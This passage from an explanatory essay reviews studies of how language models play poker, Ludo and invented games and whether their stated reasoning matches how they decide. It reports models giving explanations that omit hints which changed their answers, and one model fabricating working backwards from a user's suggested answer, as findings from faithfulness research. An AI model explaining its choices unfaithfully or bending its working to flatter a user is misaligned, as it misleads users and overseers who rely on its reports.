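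The library consists largely of rules of thumb, so the result is also evidence that heuristics can support good decisions when something reliable determines which one applies. Earlier poker programs that followed expert rules alone were far weaker than solvers. PokerSkill's rules have many more conditions than "cover when leading" does in *Jeopardy!*, and the model still makes the final decision. A user asking about a medical or financial problem rarely has an equivalent library, or code that classifies the case without error.

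### Whether the action changes with the hand

The losses in these tests don't show directly whether a model responds to the details of each position. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) measured this for three small open models, from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, in five games simple enough for the CFR+ algorithm to solve almost exactly. The games included Liar's Dice, in which players bid on dice they can't all see, and two small versions of poker.

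In 38 combinations of model, game and opponent, the equilibrium player varied its action with the position. The model took the same action regardless of what it could see in 10 of these, always varied its action with the position in 8, and fell in between in the remaining 20. A player who always bets may do no worse than a thoughtful one over a few hands, so those 10 cases could easily have gone unnoticed from the final score alone.

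In that test, the models always gave their most likely answer, which can exaggerate how rigid they are. If a model slightly prefers betting with every hand, it will bet every time, even if it is much less sure about some hands than others. When Kingston and colleagues allowed a little randomness in a wider set of 46 cases, the number in which the model always took the same action fell from 16 to 5. But randomness alone can make actions vary, so the drop doesn't show that the models were using the details of the position.

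Kingston and colleagues then tested whether the models acted on their own estimates. After each move, they asked the model in a separate request how likely the opponent was to hold each possible hand. They calculated which actions would be best if those probabilities were right, and compared them with the action the model had taken. Overall, the models chose one of the best actions 39% to 53% of the time, compared with about 37% by chance. Where a model's action responded to the position, Qwen beat chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral by 17, while OLMo did slightly worse than chance.

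Even these small models' estimates were weakly related to their actions, except for OLMo's. This doesn't prove that a model ignored its estimate when it acted, because the two requests described the opponent differently and the model may have formed a new estimate each time. The estimates were also inaccurate. On average, each model would have had to move at least a quarter of its total probability to match the correct estimate for an equilibrium opponent.

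### Larger forced bets and smaller stacks

A model that followed one fixed policy would play the same way however much was at risk. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested this in July with six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They seated six copies of the same model at a table, gave each 1,000 chips, and raised the big blind from 10 chips to 50, 100 and then 200. At each blind level, each model played 30 sessions of 100 hands.

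Five of the six models played fewer hands as the forced bets rose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reacted most, with the share of hands it played falling by about 5 percentage points with each increase. GPT-5.4 started by playing about 45% of hands, the most of any model, and responded mainly by raising less. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. It was already very selective when the forced bets were lowest, winning 81% of the hands it entered, so it could have been following a fixed policy or judging that those hands were still worth playing.

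This is good evidence that most of the models didn't use a single fixed policy, but it doesn't show that they adjusted correctly. Entering a hand takes more chips when the blinds are larger, but the pot is also larger. If the pot holds only the big blind and a small blind half its size, a player entering for 200 chips to win 300 needs the same 40% chance of winning as one entering for 10 to win 15. Larger blinds do leave the player with fewer chips for later rounds. A stack of 1,000 covers 100 big blinds at the lowest level and only five at the highest.

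The usual advice with five big blinds is to go all in or fold, because calling uses a fifth of the stack and leaves few useful options later. GPT-5.4's raising rate instead fell by about 4 percentage points per level, while the share of hands it played fell by only about 2, so it replaced some raises with calls. A rule of being more careful whenever the amounts are large would produce that pattern. Some models behaved similarly in the hypothetical gambles.

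When Rong and colleagues gave only one player a smaller stack, most models played more cautiously in that seat. In the slot machine experiments, by contrast, models often bet a larger share of their balance after losing. But the situations differ because the slot machine players had lost the money themselves and could try to win it back.

Four of the six models also played and raised about as often at a table of mixed models as against copies of themselves. GPT-5.4 became more aggressive in the mixed games and won 31% of all hands, nearly twice an equal share, while Gemini became even more cautious and won 8%. A good player would often change more than the other four did, since bluffing works better against someone who folds too much. The models therefore adjusted more consistently to the size of the bets than to their opponents.

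### A grudge in Ludo

Poker strategy is widely published online, so a model may play partly by recalling it. Ludo has received much less study. Players roll a die, choose which of their four pieces to move round the board, and can send a rival's piece back to the start by landing on it. For *LUDOBENCH*, Jain and Kumar (2026) wrote 480 positions that each force a particular choice, such as capturing a piece or bringing a new one into play. They compared the choices of six older or small models with those of a program that searches two moves ahead.

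The models agreed with the program 40% to 46% of the time. This rate is hard to interpret because the program won only 59% of its games against a simple scoring rule, so some of its moves may be no better than the alternatives. A player choosing at random between two legal moves would agree with the program about half the time.

When a player could either capture a rival's piece or move one of its own to the finish, DeepSeek's chat model always captured and the search program always finished. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to do nearly the opposite of DeepSeek's model, agreeing with the program in 88% of positions about finishing a piece but in only 5% of those about bringing new pieces into play. Each model seems to have favoured one kind of progress, so it looked competent only when the position called for that kind.

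Jain and Kumar also showed the models identical boards with different stories about what had happened earlier. In one version, the story gave the model a reason to hold a grudge against a rival, and some of its moves changed. If the rival will behave the same way from here on whatever the story, the best move stays the same. The history could be useful if a rival who has attacked before is more likely to attack again, but that would be a reason to protect a threatened piece, not to take revenge, so it would help to know which moves changed.

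### A game invented for the test

For *Legal Is Not Good*, Lucca (2026) invented a game, hexfolk, in November, so that there would be no published strategy for it. Two players compete on an island of hexagonal tiles, capturing villages, collecting income and buying units. A player wins by taking the enemy capital or by having the higher score after 30 rounds. No existing model could have seen the game in training, although its mechanics resemble those of other strategy games.

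The main tests used two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B. When they wrote their moves freely, 98% of their decisions were invalid. Lucca then gave them a numbered list of legal moves to choose from, which eliminated invalid decisions. Each model still lost all 50 of its games to a rule of thumb a few lines long: capture a city if possible, make any attack that will win, keep units at the cities, then gather resources, do research and advance.

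Both models also did worse than a player that picked legal moves at random. Llama won 10% of its games against it, and Ministral won 2%. Lucca had predicted in writing that they would beat it. They lost partly because they ended their turns too early. Llama averaged 0.9 useful actions per turn and Ministral 0.4, compared with 2.8 for the random player, and both left money unspent.

"End turn" was always the last option on the list, so Lucca shuffled the options to check whether their order was causing the problem. He retested Llama and a small Qwen model running on his own machine, and neither did clearly better. The shuffled lists also showed that Llama chose the first move 62% of the time, compared with the 22% expected if it had picked evenly. A move's position on the list had no bearing on whether it was good, so this is a particularly clear case of a decision that depends on an irrelevant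 cue.

Language models may still be able to play an unfamiliar game well despite these results. Lucca didn't test any frontier models, and a different kind of model did much better. Nimble, a decision model that returns probabilities for a list of options instead of writing text, won all 50 games against the random player. It won 20 games against the rule of thumb and lost 27, a difference too small to show which was stronger.

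The rule of thumb beat a program that tried every legal move and chose the one with the best immediate result, winning 69% of their games to the program's 30%. Its short list of priorities amounted to a plan for the whole game, while the other program calculated more but looked only one step ahead. But a program that searched further, taking about 60 milliseconds per move, beat the rule of thumb in 95% of games.

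## Whether a model's explanation shows how it decided

Most models will readily explain a choice, but the explanation can be clear, sensible and confident without describing how the model made that choice. Asking the model is still much easier than inferring how it decides from its answers to hundreds of altered questions or its play in thousands of poker hands.

A model's explanation of its decision can mislead in three ways. The model can reason correctly and then act against its reasoning, which a careful reader can catch. It can give reasons that leave out whatever changed its answer, which researchers can find only by removing that influence and asking again. Or it can describe a standard method when its internal computation followed another, which researchers can check only by looking inside the model.

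### Right working, wrong button

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues at Johannes Kepler University Linz and Google DeepMind measured the knowing-doing gap in Gemma 2, an older family of small and medium-sized open-weight models from Google.

In their main task, the player faces a row of coloured buttons. Each button pays random rewards around its own fixed average, which the player doesn't know, and the player has 50 presses to collect as much as possible. Pressing the best button so far is a safe choice, but an untried one might be better. A standard method for this problem, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, gives each button the value

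average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times the player has pressed that button and t is the total number of presses. The player then presses the button with the highest value. The square root is large for a button with few presses and infinite for a button with none, so the method tries every button at least once.

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B to write out this algorithm, calculate the values and act on them. The model often got the exact numbers wrong, so they counted its working as correct if the highest value belonged to the right button. By that standard, 87% of the working was correct. But when the working was correct, the model pressed the right button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (Elsewhere the paper gives 89% for the correct working and 64% for the presses of a familiar button,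 which doesn't change the picture.)

In the paper's example, the model had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It calculated a value of 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green, and correctly gave the untried buttons a value of infinity. It then wrote that green had the highest value and pressed it, explaining that the value was "high enough to warrant another try". The correct values for blue and green are about 1.58 and 1.62, but even with the wrong ones, the model should have pressed an untried button, because infinity is higher than either. Comparing the values with the choice reveals this mistake, but someone who reads only the last few lines will find a reasonable-sounding explanation of how the algorithm balances new buttons against familiar ones.

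Once a player has tried every button, the best of the tried buttons is the right choice, and Schmied and colleagues counted it as right. So the 58% must come entirely from presses made while at least one button was still untried. On those presses, the model followed a rule of thumb, to press whichever button had given the best reward so far, even though its own working pointed to a new one. A separate experiment supports this. When the researchers made the model try every button once at the start, it played almost as well as the UCB algorithm.

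The habit doesn't always hurt performance. In games with 20 buttons, the 9B and 27B models lost less reward over 50 presses than UCB did, probably because UCB uses 20 of those presses to try each button once. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the model didn't follow its working than that it made a bad decision. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, had a habit that is harder to defend. When one button appeared many times in the history, the model tended to press it again even if another had given more reward.

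Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning on the rewards from the game. Both models lost less reward afterwards. With ten buttons, the share of buttons that the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points, and an extra reward for trying new ones raised it from 50% to 70%. In noughts and crosses, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the 2B model's average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Schmied and colleagues say that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they measured the gap only in the untrained 27B model. Their results therefore show that training improved the models' play, but don't show whether it made their actions follow from their reasoning more often.

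The gap between what models say and what they do varies across tests. Models in the Leduc and limit hold'em tests usually did what they had argued for. But several of the football agents wrote code for the Kelly rule that never placed a bet, and models under heavy penalties answered questions even when their stated confidence was low enough that they should have abstained.

### Planted hints

Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice question and adds that they think the answer is B. If the model chooses B but would have chosen C without that remark, an accurate explanation would mention the remark. Researchers can test this by asking each question with and without a hint, then checking the explanations in cases where the hint switched the model's answer to the hinted one. They call an explanation faithful if it acknowledges the hint.

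*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with the method of testing explanations by planting cues. In 2023 they used cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues shifted models' answers on a range of tasks, but the explanations didn't mention them. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. By Young's account, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length did not indicate faithfulness.

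Young used the same kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions from a general knowledge test and GPQA Diamond, once without a hint and once with each kind. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of about 36,000 runs. In those runs, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

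The rates also varied by the kind of hint. They were lowest for hints that appealed to consistency, at 35.5%, and for sycophancy hints, which suggest an answer the model might tend to agree with, at 53.9%. Young had expected the lowest rates for hints hidden in metadata and hints that exploited the grading. The sycophancy result is more worrying for anyone seeking advice, because a user who mentions which option they prefer may get that option back, with an explanation that reads like an independent opinion.

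These percentages depend a lot on how researchers grade the traces. In related work, Young applied three automated graders to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On sycophancy hints, agreement between graders was as low as 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Graders may disagree partly because a trace can mention a hint without indicating that it affected the answer, for example when the user's suggestion is followed by an argument for the same answer on other grounds.

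The test may also count some faithful explanations as unfaithful. A model that is unsure between two options might change its answer after almost any change to the prompt, and sometimes it will switch to the hinted option by coincidence. In those cases the hint didn't cause the switch, so an explanation can be faithful without mentioning it.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on whether the hint is misleading. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that flags misleading hints but not accurate ones would have a poor average score and still warn users when they most need it. But the study covers only one model and one kind of puzzle, so it isn't enough reason to dismiss the low rates found elsewhere.

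Users who see only the final answer learn even less. With a simple keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answers that followed them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the model, the trace acknowledged the hint and the answer didn't, and in 11.8% neither did. An answer that omits the hint gives the user no reason to discount that answer. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it, but the answer could equally omit the hint because it is a short summary that leaves out most of the trace.

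### Adding without carrying

A hint test shows that an explanation leaves something out, but not what the model did instead. Researchers have to examine the model's activations to find that out. They have made the most progress with arithmetic, because the problems are short and the possible methods are well known.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four older open-weight models, including Llama 3 8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in one step, with no written working. The researchers found that the models use something between memorised answers and a general procedure like the column subtraction that children learn at school.

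Nikankin and colleagues replaced parts of the model's activations with those from a different problem to see whether the answer changed. They found that about 200 neurons (units that each produce a single number) in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce most of the correct answers. Most of these neurons followed rules that a person can recognise. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it made numbers in that range slightly more likely as answers. Others responded to simpler patterns, such as whether the first number is even. For 226 − 68, many such rules each add a little support for 158, and together they make it the most likely answer. They call this a "bag of heuristics".

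They then switched neurons off to check that the model was using the rules to get its answers. Switching off the neurons for one rule cut accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems where the rule applied, and had less effect on other problems. Switching off neurons from several of the rules that applied to a particular problem lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number from unrelated rules.

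There are two reasons to be cautious about generalising. The researchers chose the categories of rule, and they acknowledge that this may have imposed human ideas on the model. The models they studied also receive a number like 226 as a single unit, without the separate digits that a carrying procedure needs. A model that receives digits one at a time might learn something closer to the school method.

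The word "heuristic" can also mislead here, because a rule of thumb for betting or travelling would settle the answer by itself, and none of these neurons does. Changing 226 to 227 changes which rules apply, so a model made of crude rules can still respond to every relevant detail, as a long enough rulebook can in *Jeopardy!*. Behavioural tests remain necessary because we can't tell from the simple rules inside a model whether its decisions follow the facts.

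Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 with how the model explained its answer, a comparison Nikankin and colleagues didn't make. Inside the model, one path of computation produced a rough estimate of 92. A parallel path used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, which was the model's answer. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

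Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding numbers without written steps. If so, its explanation need not match its method. The model had also answered in one word before anyone asked for an explanation, so it had no written working to consult. A model that wrote out the carrying step before answering might well have used that step.

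### From sums to decisions

The model's explanation of 36 + 59 justifies the answer, but it does not accurately describe what the model did. Anyone can check that 6 and 9 make 15 and that carrying the 1 gives 95, whatever method the model used.

That failure matters more with decisions, because sound arguments are often available on both sides. Claude Opus 5 recommended the fixed return for the pension fund in one answer and the gamble in another, and gave relevant reasons each time. Checking whether each reason is true won't reveal why the model favoured one set of reasons over the other.

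The arithmetic example shows that a model can describe a method it didn't use, and that the description can sound natural. It doesn't show how often this happens when a model gives advice, because the sums take one step and have one right answer, while advice involves weighing considerations over several paragraphs. The tracing method is also far from ready for such cases. According to Anthropic, it captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and interpreting the result takes a few hours for a prompt of tens of words.

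Anthropic's researchers traced two cases that are somewhat closer to advice. In a maths problem, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't easily calculate, and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote down a cosine of 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5, and the tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model changed its working to reach the new one. But when the problem needed the square root of 0.64 instead, which the model could work out itself, it calculated it correctly whatever the user had suggested.

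The other case is more reassuring, because the diagnosis in the model's explanation had affected its choice. A prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen, and the model had to suggest one more symptom to ask about. It suggested disturbed vision and explained that the signs pointed to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never used that word, but the model's activations represented the condition before it answered. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem better. However, this is only one example, and it was a textbook case.

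Reasoning before a judgement doesn't necessarily correct a bad rule of thumb. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how models judge sources of information, some of which reported impossible statistics. The models trusted sources whose methods sounded plausible, and impossible statistics changed their trust by at most 0.03 on the study's scale. This was true of every model, whether or not it reasoned first. Someone reading the reasoning might assume that the model had checked the figures, when it had trusted the source because of how the methods were worded.

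### When the written steps do the work

Hint tests and one-step sums may understate how much reasoning traces show about how a model reached its answer. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, so on a problem with many steps, the trace may contain part of the computation that produces the answer.

The difficulty of the question seems to matter. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained a simple program, called a probe, to predict the model's final answer from its activations partway through its written reasoning. A second program tried to predict the answer from the text alone. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probe could identify the final answer long before the second program could. The model had effectively settled on an answer but kept writing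 as though it were still working it out.

Boppana and colleagues found genuine reasoning on difficult science questions from GPQA Diamond, where the answer developed over the course of the trace. The text changed course or expressed a sudden insight almost only in answers where the probe also detected a large shift. Stopping the model once the probe predicted the answer with high confidence saved up to 80% of the text on the easy questions and up to 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy.

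Researchers can also test a trace by altering it. Young describes experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on the altered part. The effect varied substantially between tasks, so whether a model's traces matter depends partly on the task.

Writing out their reasoning helped even the Gemma models whose final button press often contradicted it. With ten buttons, they tried 40% to 65% of them when they wrote their reasoning first and about 25% when they didn't. Training the 2B model without written reasoning barely brought it to the level it reached with reasoning and no training. The written reasoning therefore affected the model's play.

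Much everyday advice probably resembles the easy questions more than the hard ones. In the car wash experiments, most of the open-weight models strongly favoured walking before writing anything. If a model then writes about exercise and fuel, that explanation may come from a preference it already had. In a season of football betting, by contrast, the agent has to fit a statistical model and compare hundreds of odds, and its written work and code determine many of the bets.

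A model can also do real computation in its trace and still leave out something that influenced its answer. Young's hint test included 198 difficult questions from GPQA Diamond, so a question's difficulty doesn't guarantee that the model will acknowledge a hint. The model might use calculation to narrow the options to two, then choose between them because of the user's hint. For that reason, some researchers set a lower standard than complete faithfulness. As Young reports, they argue that a trace is still useful for monitoring if it tends to reveal dangerous behaviour, even when it doesn't describe every influence on the answer.

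One way to make an explanation more reliable is to have its written steps produce the answer. Young cites work by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a program, and running the program gives the answer. But this works only for questions that can be written as programs, and it doesn't account for the inputs. One of the football agents, for example, ran correct staking code on a badly wrong estimate.

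### How wrong advice affects people

A misleading explanation would do less harm if people treated it sceptically. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants to see how access to AI affects whether people answer a question at all. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. All participants could decline to answer, and those with access to AI could also see a reply from Step 3.5 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

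When no money was at stake, people without AI were right 27.5% of the time, and people with it were right 9.2% of the time. With AI, the share of questions people declined to answer also fell, from 36% to 6% in the first experiment and from 44% to 3% in a repeat with wrong answers prepared in advance.

The second experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of the participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one.

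| | Declined to answer | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| AI available, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

Using AI nearly doubled people's confidence when money was at stake, and raised it to about two and a half times its former level when it wasn't. When money was at stake, people without AI already answered too often and lost an average of 1.3 cents per question. With AI they lost 6.4 cents, although they would have lost nothing by declining every question. Language models made much the same mistake when researchers penalised their errors.

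The stakes made people somewhat more careful. They asked for advice on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and more of their answers were right. In the next experiment, which reminded participants of the payments at every question, people with AI declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%. That was still far below the 41% among people without AI who faced the same payments. Showing the advice automatically instead of on request produced similar results.

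Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong, but the participants didn't know it was wrong. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on other subjects has some reason to trust one about a film, and the experiments never tested advice that was usually right. The researchers also chose the questions because models tend to get them wrong. Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often answered them correctly, though all the newer models the researchers checked failed on the hardest. The results show how much bad advice can affect people, but not how often they receive it.

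One of the researchers, Walter Quattrociocchi, calls the underlying problem "epistemia", or treating fluent language as a sign of knowledge. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, he describes asking six models and 50 people to rate news sources and justify their ratings. The ratings were often similar, but the models' justifications drew on patterns in language, while people referred to facts and experience. He concludes that models can't represent truth or form beliefs, which goes well beyond what the experiment showed. If a model's explanation is an unreliable guide to how it decided, then neither a poor justification nor a good one can prove how well it reasoned.

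The film experiments also tested answers rather than explanations, because the model had instructions to reply briefly. An explanation may add less to people's confidence than one would expect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people made decisions with advice from an AI system that explained its verdict, explained its uncertainty or gave no explanation. Their average confidence was 5.70, 5.78 and 5.78 respectively on a scale from 1 to 7, which is not a meaningful difference. They were more confident when the system's certainty was high (about 5.9) than when it was low (about 5.6).

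Having a person make the final decision doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people 122 questions that an AI model had answered with low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, their accuracy didn't improve significantly, and they adopted the wrong answer more often than not. This imbalance didn't appear when people worked on smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers.
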